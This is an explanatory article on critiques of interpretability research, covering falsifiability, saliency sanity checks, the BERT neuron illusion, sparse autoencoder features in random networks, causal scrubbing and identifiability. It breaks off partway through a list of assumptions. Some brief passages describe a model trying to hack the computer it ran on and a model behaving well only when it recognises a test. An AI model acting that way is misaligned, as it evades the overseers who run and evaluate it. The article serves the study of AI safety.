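# Critiques of interpretability research and its claims to explain AI behaviour

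## What does interpretability research claim, and what do critics object to?

Interpretability research tries to explain an AI model's behaviour in terms people can understand, usually by examining the model's internal workings. Its best-known branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to reverse-engineer the computation inside a trained network, roughly as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. The main alternative to interpretability is behavioural evaluation, in which testers give the model inputs and judge it only by its outputs. Supporters of interpretability hope it will let people predict and control AI systems, and catch dangerous behaviour that ordinary testing misses. Critics, many of whom work in the field, doubt that its findings are testable, unique, general or useful enough to support those hopes.

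### What a trained network is

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its input is a set of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or a coded version of the words in a prompt, which pass through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule. A common rule is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The unit's output is called its activation. The weights are fixed after training, but the activations change with every input.

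A training procedure, rather than a person, sets a neural network's weights, adjusting them gradually until the outputs fit a large body of data. For this reason, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that neural networks "aren't built; they're grown". Developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025).

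A developer can print out every weight in a network and still struggle to understand it. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, a review of the philosophical literature, explain that so many units interact in such complicated ways that scientists cannot easily match the units' activity to anything they recognise in the data. A network may also learn a method that no person would think of. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces), which solved the task with a Fourier transform, a technique for breaking signals into waves. Researchers worked this out only after the network had learned it.

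Single neurons are also a poor place to start because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by overlapping them. A feature is a pattern of activations that researchers take to stand for one concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes superposition as still a hypothesis for large language models, since polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks that have more neurons than they need.

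### A network small enough to read

Take a network with two inputs, a and b, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on). It has two hidden units and one output:

h1 = ReLU(a + b)

h2 = ReLU(a + b − 1)

output = h1 − 2 × h2

Its whole behaviour fits in a table. The last column gives the output after an ablation, which means switching off a component (here, by holding h2 at zero) to see what changes.

| a | b | h1 | h2 | Output | Output with h2 ablated |
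|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The intact network outputs 1 when exactly one input is on, and 0 otherwise. Ablating h2 changes the output only for the input (1,1), from 0 to 2. A researcher would conclude that h2 detects when both inputs are on, and that its function is to cancel the 2 that h1 then contributes.

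That conclusion is right for all four inputs. But when a = 2 and b = 0, h2 is active even though b is off. It is more accurate to say that h2 measures how far the sum of the inputs exceeds 1. The two descriptions are equivalent when every input is zero or one, so the researcher could not have chosen between them from the table alone.

### The methods

The small network is enough to show what the main tools do.

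A saliency map marks the parts of an input, typically the pixels of an image, to which the output is most sensitive. The map holds only near the input it was computed for. For example, if a model has two inputs, a and b, switching a on might raise the output when b is off and lower it when b is on.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect some property from a model's activations. A probe could detect "both inputs are on" from h2, by checking whether it is above 0, or equally well from h1, by checking whether it is above 1.5. So a successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not what the network does with it. Ablation does distinguish the two units, because removing h2 changes one row of the table while removing h1 changes three.

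Activation patching copies activations from one run into another to test their effect. Copying the value of h2 from the run on (1,1) into the run on (1,0) changes the output from 1 to −1, which confirms that h2 pushes the output down. Steering adds a direction to the activations to change behaviour. For example, adding 1 to h2 on every run lowers every output by 2.

In large models, researchers look for circuits, which are subsets of a network's components that they claim carry out one task. To work around polysemantic neurons, they often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to represent activations as a few active features from a large dictionary and to reconstruct the original activations from those features. An SAE can be part of a replacement model, a more readable network that stands in for part of the original.

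Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as three steps: break the network into parts, guess what each part does, and test the guess. Barez and colleagues count an analysis as mechanistic only if it examines the model's internals and also intervenes on them, by ablation, patching or steering, to establish cause and effect. By that standard, a probe or a saliency map is at most a first step toward a mechanistic analysis.

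### Lipton's objection: one word for several aims

The early conceptual criticism came before most of these tools. The models in question were then mainly classifiers, which sort an input into a category such as "malignant" or "benign". In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) noticed that papers repeatedly called their models interpretable without saying what that meant. He found at least five aims in these papers: to create trust, to find causes in the world, to check that a model will transfer to new conditions, to give a human decision-maker more information, and to make decisions fair.

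In practice, a model can meet one of these aims and fail another. Lipton retells the case of a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. This matched the data, because asthmatic patients had received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to treat first, those patients would have lost the care that kept their risk low. The model deserved trust if that means accuracy on past records, but not if it means doing well once people act on its predictions.

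Papers differ on which properties make a model interpretable. Some use the term to mean transparency, which can mean that a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, that each part has an intuitive meaning, or that the training procedure is understood well enough to prove things about it. Others mean explanations produced after the fact, which may be useful without revealing how the model works. A linear model with thousands of engineered inputs can fail the first two tests of transparency. Human brains fail all three, although people routinely explain their decisions. Lipton concluded that anyone who claims a model is interpretable should define the term and give evidence that the model meets the definition.

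Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, complained that "technical solutions have arrived ahead of technical questions", and that few researchers had asked doctors, lenders or courts what they wanted explained. He also objected to dismissing interpretability altogether. To the argument that machines need not explain their decisions because humans cannot explain theirs, he replied that nearly everyone who says this still asks other people for explanations.

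One reply to Lipton is that the different aims have a common basis. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI*, proposes a unified account in which understanding is the fundamental concept. Beisbart and Räz also favour explaining interpretability through understanding, but grant that this may not produce a single picture. A more practical reply is to do what Lipton asked and give a specific definition. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals such as better control.

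That is a real definition, but because it says "or", someone who can steer a model without predicting it would still qualify. The old ambiguity has also partly moved to the word "mechanistic". Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four uses of it, from a strict one that requires causal claims to a loose one that covers all interpretability research on language models. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, still list clarifying concepts among the field's unfinished work. Lipton's objection means that readers have to ask which aim each finding serves, though it doesn't refute any particular finding.

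### Krishnan's objection: the aims do not need interpretability

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that people should pursue the goals behind interpretability directly. As Beisbart and Räz report her argument, people want interpretability in order to justify the use of a model, to deal with bias and discrimination, and to combine a model's judgement with a human one, and each of these goals can be stated without mentioning interpretability. For example, a lender worried about discrimination could compare the model's decisions across groups and correct the disparity without examining the model's internal workings.

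Beisbart and Räz think this argument is too hasty, for two reasons. First, understanding may be worth having for its own sake, as it often is in science. Second, they suggest that interpretability may be an all-purpose means, like money. People need money even though everything it buys can be described without mentioning it.

The first reply will not persuade funders of safety work who want results. The second is stronger, but it holds only if the methods really do serve many different purposes for a reasonable amount of effort. Krishnan's question was about classifiers, but it still comes up. Barez and colleagues ask whether anyone would still need mechanistic understanding if there were another way to guarantee that a system is safe, and they report no agreement in the AI safety community on whether better training will eventually make it dispensable. They consider it indispensable in the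 near term, chiefly for diagnosing failures that behavioural evaluation misses.

### From classifiers to language models

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, machine learning research around 2020 still mostly meant image classification, and interpretability mostly meant saliency maps. Confidence in these maps was already falling. Barez and colleagues note that some saliency methods turned out to be insensitive to the parameters of the model they were supposed to explain. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that medicine and criminal justice should use models that are interpretable from the start, instead of explaining black-box models after the fact. That advice is harder to follow for language models. Researchers train networks with most weights set to zero to make them easier to understand, but accuracy tends to drop unless the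 network is made larger.

Chris Olah, then a researcher at OpenAI, coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps. His group moved to Anthropic and in 2021 switched from image models to language models. One early finding was the induction head, a component that helps a model continue a repeated pattern. Given "ABABA", it attends to what came after an earlier "A". By mid-2024 researchers were using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to extract features from models with billions of parameters.

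Many of the newcomers to interpretability research had come from AI safety, drawn by the argument that language models posed an existential risk that deeper understanding might reduce. Linguists and language-processing researchers had been analysing the insides of language models since about 2016. Saphra and Wiegreffe record their complaints that the newcomers were rediscovering known tools and repeating old disputes, such as whether a correlation between an activation and a concept shows that the model uses the concept.

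The move to safety also changed the question. A person refused a loan wants the reason for one decision, while a safety team wants to know what a model would do in situations nobody has tried, and whether it behaves well only when it recognises a test. Outputs alone may not settle that, since a model that recognises a test can adjust its behaviour. The move therefore gave interpretability researchers a better answer to Krishnan but a much harder job. Barez and colleagues write that many studies assume that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer, and that this assumption is "largely untested".

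### Three claims of rising strength

Much of the present dispute becomes easier to follow if one separates three things that an explanation might claim to do.

The most modest claim is that an explanation *describes* what happened, for example that the small network gave 0 on the input (1,1) because h2 cancelled the contribution of h1. Critics raise three objections to such descriptions. The description may be so loosely worded that no experiment could prove it wrong. It may be one of several that fit the available evidence equally well, which is called the problem of identifiability. Or it may lack faithfulness, meaning that it does not closely match the computation the model performs. This last objection is strongest when researchers study a replacement model, because it can produce the same outputs as the original through a different computation.

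A stronger claim is that an explanation *predicts* what will happen. "h2 detects when both inputs are on" describes the table perfectly but fails on (2,0), an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike those used to develop the explanation. Critics object that researchers have tested their explanations on narrow tasks and small models, and that knowing a system's parts may not be enough to predict how the whole will behave.

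The blog Astral Codex Ten recounts a case from Anthropic's published report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic used an SAE to study episodes in which the model tried to hack the computer it was running on, and found active features for security risks and unsafe code. Suppressing these features made the model more aggressive. According to the blog, the features had helped restrain the model, because recognizing something as a security risk is a reason to avoid it. The features may well have been labeled correctly, but the obvious prediction from those labels, that suppressing the features would make the model safer, was wrong.

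Critics argue that even an explanation that predicts well is worth using only if it beats a simpler method, called the baseline. This objection is more about whether explanations are useful than whether they are true. It contributed to a change at Google DeepMind, whose interpretability team shifted in 2025 from complete reverse engineering to methods it could test on practical problems.

The strongest claim is that an explanation guarantees that a network will never do certain things. For the small network, a few lines of algebra prove that the output never exceeds 1, whatever a and b are. The output is zero when their sum is negative, equals the sum when the sum is between 0 and 1, and equals 2 minus the sum after that. Researchers have no such proof for a large language model. They search part of it with imperfect tools, so they could miss a mechanism that exists. Barez and colleagues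 therefore want researchers who examined only the connections with the top tenth of importance scores to report that they found no circuit for deception among those connections, rather than that none exists.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's 2023 critique of interpretability as a route to safety disputes the claim that it can provide a guarantee. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott have since questioned whether a large network can be fully understood. Even if both criticisms are correct, a particular circuit could still be real. But even a well-tested circuit does not rule out a second mechanism in a part of the model that nobody has examined.

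## Can an interpretability claim be proved wrong?

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show that it is false. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that many explanations of neural networks are not falsifiable. Researchers often present a few striking examples, such as a photograph with the "important" pixels lit up or a row of images that strongly activate one neuron, and these give readers an intuition for what the network does. But the researchers have made no prediction that a result could contradict. Leavitt and Morcos believed that this reliance on intuition had in some cases already caused "illusory progress and misleading conclusions". They asked researchers to keep using intuition, but as a source of hypotheses to test.

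For single neurons, Leavitt and Morcos set out a ladder of hypotheses from very weak to strong. An invented case shows what changes on the way up. Suppose a researcher finds that eight of the ten photographs that most activate a neuron contain dogs. She could then claim any of the following:

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| The neuron has something to do with dogs. | Nothing in particular |
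| The neuron's average activation is higher for dogs than for any other animal. | A higher average for wolves, say |
| Ablating the neuron lowers accuracy on dogs by at least 10 points and on every other animal by less than 1 point, in photographs from a new source. | A small drop for dogs, a large drop for cats, or a result that holds only in the old photographs |

The loosest claim, that a neuron is related to dogs, is hard to prove wrong because almost any result can be made to fit it. If the neuron also responds to wolves, a defender can say that wolves look like dogs, and if it responds to sofas, that dogs lie on sofas. The claim that the neuron responds more strongly to dogs on average can be proved wrong, but it only describes when the neuron is active, and the rest of the network may ignore that activity. Only a claim about ablation, such as that removing the neuron makes the network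 worse at recognising dogs, concerns what the network does with the neuron.

### Saliency maps of scrambled networks

Researchers can also test a method of explanation by running it on a network that has nothing to explain. If the method produces the same explanations, they are not evidence of what the original network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) applied this test to image classifiers, ranging from small networks that read handwritten digits to Inception v3, a large network trained on photographs.

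"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests. In the first, the researchers replaced a network's weights with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working down, and compared the saliency map at each stage with the original. In the second, they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a network until it got more than 95% of the training examples right. It could only do this by memorising them, and on new images it did no better than guessing. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. The paper gives the example of an explanation of medical scans that stays the same after someone assigns the diagnoses at random. Such an explanation cannot have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

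Some methods passed. The plain gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would alter the network's score, changed substantially in both tests. So did GradCAM, which makes a similar calculation at a late layer of the network. But Guided Backpropagation, which alters the gradient by discarding negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map however much of the network the researchers scrambled. Its maps looked much like the output of a simple edge detector, which traces outlines in a picture without using a trained model or training data. This helps to explain why people had found the maps convincing, since a crisp outline of a bird looks like a good reason for answering "bird".

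The results for other methods depended on how the researchers measured similarity. One of these was integrated gradients, which adds up gradients over scaled versions of the image. Adebayo and colleagues ranked the pixels by importance in the old and new maps and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. When they included whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, the agreement fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The maps stayed similar if they ignored the sign, and a person could still make out the bird after they had randomised several blocks of layers. A user who judged these maps by eye could therefore easily mistake a scrambled network's map for that of a working one.

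*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later criticised these tests, showing that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images. Its experiments used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, so that a good map of a trained network should look clearly different from a map of a random one. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on these tasks, and the paper found no reason in the sanity checks to prefer either. It also pointed out that nobody knows what the correct saliency map is.

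This partly defends Guided Backpropagation by showing that the method can respond to what a network has learned, which the earlier results had seemed to rule out. But someone with an ordinary photograph and one map still cannot tell whether the map reflects the network or the photograph.

Researchers still use the weight test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new kind of image classifier, found that randomising the weights changed the maps considerably, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions are the ones the model really uses. That conclusion goes further than the test allows, because a map that changes with the weights could still highlight the wrong pixels. Passing the test removes one reason to distrust a map but doesn't show that the map is right.

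### The neuron that seemed to recognise song titles

A claim about a neuron can look well supported and still fail on new data. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They collected 624,712 sentences from four datasets (Quora questions, two selections from Wikipedia, and novels) and looked at which sentences most strongly activated particular neurons in the final layer.

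In the Quora set, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they were accounts of events that began with a date. In the novels, they described people taking things out of coats, pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had looked only at Quora would have called this a neuron for song titles, and the top examples would have supported that label.

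Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences to see how common the problem was. They knew which dataset each set came from but not how the researchers had chosen the sentences.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) |
| Highest score along a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) |
| At random | 29 | 4 (14%) |

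A random direction is a mixture of all 768 neurons in arbitrary proportions. The 14% figure for random sentences shows that the annotators did not see patterns in everything. But the neurons did no better than random directions, so a visible pattern is no evidence that a particular neuron has a special role. The annotators also found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets.

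Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences in activation space. Sentences with similar meanings have similar activations, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the kind of sentence at the far end changes from one dataset to the next.

Their results do not rule out meaningful directions in BERT. They checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. Between 23% and 30% of the neuron-word pairs they tested showed such a trend within a single dataset, but only about 7% showed one in both the novels and the Wikipedia question-answering set. They advised testing an interpretation on several datasets before believing it.

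### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were meant to find cleaner units of meaning than single neurons, but the same doubt applies to them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes how Heap and colleagues (2025) applied SAEs to transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, with randomly set weights. The SAEs still found features that looked interpretable. These features cannot represent concepts learned in training, because the networks had not been trained.

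The features an SAE finds in a random network likely come from the text itself. Text has a lot of structure before a network processes it, and random layers distort that structure without destroying it. An SAE can therefore find a feature for a group of related words in a network that has computed nothing useful about them.

The finding leaves open whether a trained network has better features than a random one. It does mean that researchers need to compare the two. In an invented example, a researcher examines 100 features from a trained model and judges that 60 are meaningful. This sounds impressive until she examines 100 features from a random copy of the model and judges that 50 of those are meaningful too. The difference is 10 percentage points, and its standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary by luck of the draw, is

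√(0.6 × 0.4/100 + 0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.07, or 7 points.

The difference is about 1.4 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of roughly 2, so she cannot distinguish it from chance. This doesn't prove that the models are equally interpretable. If she had found the same percentages with about 190 features from each model, the difference would have just crossed the threshold. Even then, her evidence that training had produced meaningful features would be the extra 10 points, not the original 60%.

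### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons* takes its name from a 2009 brain-imaging experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signals appeared to track the emotional content of the pictures. The analysis had not corrected for multiple comparisons. If researchers test 1,000 places where no link exists, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, they should expect about 50 false alarms.

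The paper runs a small version of the salmon experiment on BERT. It randomises the whole network, feeds in 300 sentences from film reviews, and looks for activation patterns that correlate with whether a review is positive. Some correlations appear significant, but the usual correction for multiple comparisons would remove them. The harder cases are methods that do much better than guessing on a trained network but no better than they do on a random one.

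The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated target and a margin of error. Researchers would specify which questions about the network an explanation has to answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will score mistakes. An explanation e then has an average error

L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

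where D measures how far apart two answers are.

The small network from the previous section shows why the choice of questions matters. Its table contained eight outputs, four from the intact network and four with h2 ablated. The explanation "the network adds its two inputs" gets only the intact output for (1,1) wrong, so if each wrong answer counts as 1, its average error is 1/8. But a researcher who asked only about the ablated network would have given it a perfect score.

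For the margin of error, *The Dead Salmons* proposes running the same method on many randomised copies of the network. If k of B random copies score at least as well as the trained network, the probability of a result this good under the assumption of random computation is estimated as

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is about 0.01. Twenty copies are enough to get just below 0.05, the conventional threshold.

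The paper tries this test on probes, using 100 random copies each time. Probes that classified film reviews as positive or negative did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer, although the gap between the two grew in the later layers. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers.

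The trained network did better in a third experiment, which used probes to recover the latitude and longitude of places from their names in a small language model, Pythia-160m. The model's initial word representations already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was far too large to be chance. So the stricter test does not reject everything, and in this case it separated what the model had computed from what was already in its input.

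*The Dead Salmons* also responds to the view that these failures belong to particular methods and that better methods will fix them. It argues that many of the fixes so far, such as limiting a probe's complexity, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one case at a time. It makes an exception for exploratory work, which aims to produce hypotheses rather than test them. That exception is reasonable, but it gives researchers some responsibility to say which kind of work they are doing, since readers can easily mistake a striking feature in an exploratory study for a finding when it is only a suggestion.

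### Interventions that can fail

Researchers who work on causal methods reply to Leavitt and Morcos that interventions such as ablation and activation patching test predictions that can turn out false. In the small network, the account of h2 would have been wrong if ablating h2 had changed three rows of the table instead of one.

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced in 2022, turns this into a general procedure:

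1. The researcher writes down a hypothesis stating which parts of the network matter for a task and what information each part carries.
2. She works out which swaps should then be harmless. If a part carries only the answer to some question, she should be able to replace its activation with the one it has on any other input with the same answer. If a part doesn't matter, its activation on any input at all should do.
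3. She makes these swaps throughout the network, choosing the replacement inputs at random, and repeats this over many inputs.
4. She compares the performance of the altered network with that of the original. A large drop counts against the hypothesis.

Suppose she leaves h1 alone and tests the hypothesis that h2 carries only the answer to "are both inputs on?". Since h2 is 0 for all three inputs where the answer is no, and 1 for (1,1), the permitted swaps change nothing and the hypothesis passes. She then tests the false hypothesis that h2 carries only the answer to "is a on?". This permits swaps between (1,0), where h2 is 0, and (1,1), where h2 is 1. With the wrong value of h2, the output for (1,0) changes from 1 to −1, and the output for (1,1) changes from 0 to 2. If all inputs are equally common, a quarter of the outputs are now wrong, which refutes the hypothesis.

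Redwood also tried the method on real language models. The simple account of induction heads, the components that continue repeated patterns, preserved only part of the model's performance, and a more detailed account preserved more. Leavitt and Morcos wanted researchers to test and revise their explanations in roughly this way.

Causal scrubbing has several known weaknesses, two of which appear in the small network. First, errors can cancel out. Under the false hypothesis about a, the average output across all inputs is 0.5, exactly as in the intact network, so a researcher who compared only the averages would have missed the mistake. Second, a hypothesis can pass because it rules out too little. The hypothesis "h2 depends on everything about the input" permits no swaps between different inputs, so it can never fail. A passing score is therefore impressive only if the hypothesis permitted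 many swaps.

The swaps can also produce combinations of activations that never occur in normal use, such as h1 = 2 with h2 = 0. A large network's response to these combinations may reveal little about how it usually works. A competing hypothesis may also pass the same test, as the other description of h2 does here.

Ablation can also seem to refute a true claim. *The Dead Salmons* describes a network in which two units each copy the input, and the output is on if either unit is on. Ablating one unit doesn't change the output, because the other still copies the input. A researcher who had predicted a change would wrongly conclude that the ablated unit played no part. Language models contain similar backup pathways, so a failed prediction may be due to a flaw in the experiment rather than in the explanation.

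Researchers also disagree about what a successful intervention shows. They sometimes patch only the part of an activation that lies along a particular direction. Makelov and colleagues (2023) argued that this can change the output by activating a different pathway from the one under study, creating the illusion that the direction carries the information in normal use. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, replied that even intuitive and desirable explanations count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the illusions Makelov's group had found in practice to how the group trained and evaluated the method, but credited its examples with moving the field forward.

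The two groups are disputing a specific claim using specific experiments, which is hard to reconcile with the broadest charge of unfalsifiability. But causal methods need the random-network control as much as the others do. *The Dead Salmons* cites work by Sutter and colleagues (2025) in which methods for matching a network to a simpler causal model could produce explanations even for random networks.

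### How much current work meets the standard

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) go further than Leavitt and Morcos, arguing that interpretability could become a way of evaluating models, alongside benchmarks, if its claims were falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is reproducible if the method identifies the same mechanism each time and the interpretation still holds when the inputs change. It is predictive if it indicates in advance how the model will behave in cases nobody has tested.

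Their main example is a model that translates English into Spanish and has to choose a gender for "the doctor". Suppose every doctor in the data is a man, every man is a doctor, and one neuron is active whenever the model picks the masculine form. The neuron might detect doctors, which would mean the model infers gender from profession. Or it might detect men, in which case the model is correctly using the masculine form for a man. Both readings fit the data, so a researcher who wants to claim the model is biased has to find sentences that distinguish them, such as one about a female doctor.

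Lee and colleagues accept that causal and mechanistic work comes closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard than heatmaps and visualisations do, but they think it often falls short. Intervening on a feature may affect several behaviours, the same intervention may work on one input and fail on a similar one, and several features may appear to control the same behaviour. They cite a refusal feature that researchers found with an SAE on chat conversations, but that failed to carry over to ordinary web text.

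They grade four families of methods:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family of methods meets all three conditions. Concept bottleneck models first predict concepts that experts have chosen, such as signs of disease in an X-ray, and then base their answer on those concepts. Attention explanations show which words a model gives weight to as it processes a text.

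Lee and colleagues assigned these grades by informed judgement, not by scoring a sample of studies. The table also leaves out circuit analysis and activation patching, where the case for falsifiability is strongest. Strictly speaking, falsifiability is a property of claims rather than methods. The same method can produce the claims "This SAE feature is about danger" and "suppressing this SAE feature will double the refusal rate", but only the second gives a critic a specific result to check.

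The closest thing to a count of how many published interpretability claims are falsifiable comes from Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*. They had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test whether their explanations were faithful to the model, and 11% claimed to define interpretability or explainability formally. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them.

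The 56% figure probably overstates how much of this work tests its explanations in ways that could refute them. The survey recorded what papers claimed to do without judging the quality of their tests, and a weak faithfulness test may be nearly impossible to fail. None of the survey's 20 questions covered falsifiability, but Moshkovitz and colleagues do include it in a checklist for future papers, as the question of whether any experiment could refute the main claim. They offer the sanity checks of Adebayo and colleagues as an example to follow.

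Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods in a recent project. About 38% had run sanity checks and 35% had used a quantitative measure of correctness, while 44% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Five had not evaluated their explanations but expected them to be correct because the explanations matched their existing beliefs.

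## Is there only one correct explanation of a network?

More than one explanation of a network can pass every test that researchers give it. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and some stated assumptions leave only one possible value for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to neural networks, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the agreed standard of evidence. The paper argues that interpretability researchers have mostly taken for granted that their explanations are identifiable.

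The small network from the first section, where h1 = ReLU(a + b), h2 = ReLU(a + b − 1) and the output is h1 − 2 × h2, shows how identifiability can fail. The two descriptions of h2 given there each belong to a complete account of the network. In the arithmetical account, h1 adds the inputs, which for 0s and 1s means counting how many are on, and h2 is the amount by which the total exceeds 1. In the logical account, any input other than 0 counts as on, and true and false have the values 1 and 0. Here h1 is "a or b" plus "a and b", and h2 is "a and b". The output is therefore "a or b" minus "a and b", which is 1 when exactly one input is on.

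| a | b | h1 as a total | h1 as OR plus AND | Output predicted by arithmetic | Output predicted by logic | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two accounts predict the same outputs for every input made of 0s and 1s, and they also predict the same outputs when h2 is ablated. Their predictions differ only for the input (2,0), where the arithmetical account is right.

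Anyone who looks at the formula for h1 can see this without running a test. But researchers who study a large model usually have to work from its activations and outputs on a sample of inputs, so they are like someone who has seen only the first four rows. Whether that is a problem depends on how the network will be used. If it will only ever receive 0s and 1s, it makes no practical difference which account is true.

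### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues wanted to know how many rival explanations of a network meet the field's own standards. They trained a network on the same function as in the example, but gave it two hidden layers of three units each. This network is small enough for a computer to list every possible circuit.

Méloux and colleagues divided an explanation into two parts: the algorithm that the network carries out, and the place in the network where each step happens. Some researchers look for the place first, by finding a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then working out what its parts do. Following this approach, Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that gave the right answer on all the test data. They then looked for ways to label each unit in these circuits with a logic gate, such as AND or OR,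 that fitted its activations. The average circuit had 535.8 valid sets of labels, for a total of 45,543 interpretations.

Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. To test a match, they patch the activations that supposedly hold one step of the algorithm and check whether the output changes as the algorithm's would. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 ways to compute the network's function from simple logic gates and tried two of them. Both matched the network perfectly, and there were 159 different ways of placing them in it.

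Some of these explanations must be closely related. The network in the previous section, in which either of two identical units could switch on the output, has three perfect circuits: the first unit, the second unit, and both together. Few people would call these three different theories of how the network works. In the example network, by contrast, only one circuit works, because removing either hidden unit or any connection makes at least one answer wrong. Yet there are still two accounts of what h1 does.

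So the totals overstate the number of seriously different theories, but the result does not depend on them. Two different algorithms passed a causal test with perfect scores, and the test gave no reason to prefer either. Méloux and colleagues also considered choosing the simplest explanation, but in their experiments simplicity could not single one out. They also doubted that researchers should reject a completely different algorithm because it needs one more unit.

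Larger networks had more explanations. Increasing the width of the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to place an algorithm from 8 to 3,700. None of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement.

Encouragingly, networks that had to learn several functions at once had fewer explanations, although the decline stopped being statistically significant after four functions. A network with more to do probably has less spare capacity, so fewer circuits can do the same job. Language models learn an enormous number of tasks, so they might have fewer rival explanations for each one than their size suggests. Nobody can check this by listing every circuit in a language model, because there are far too many.

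Méloux and colleagues took one step towards larger networks by training one to tell handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 working circuits. If the earlier layers contain any working circuit, the whole network has at least that many. They accept that toy networks differ drastically from language models, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should explain why.

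### Matching a network to almost any algorithm

The matches in that experiment linked each step of an algorithm to particular units. In a language model, information is usually spread over many units, so researchers allow a wider range of matches. They transform the activations with a function called an alignment map, then look for the algorithm's steps in the result. They swap values there and transform the activations back.

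The map is normally linear, and in practice it rotates the activations. But causal abstraction, the theory behind these experiments, does not require a linear map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under certain conditions any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm that solves it.

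Their proof rests on five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite pieces of text can.
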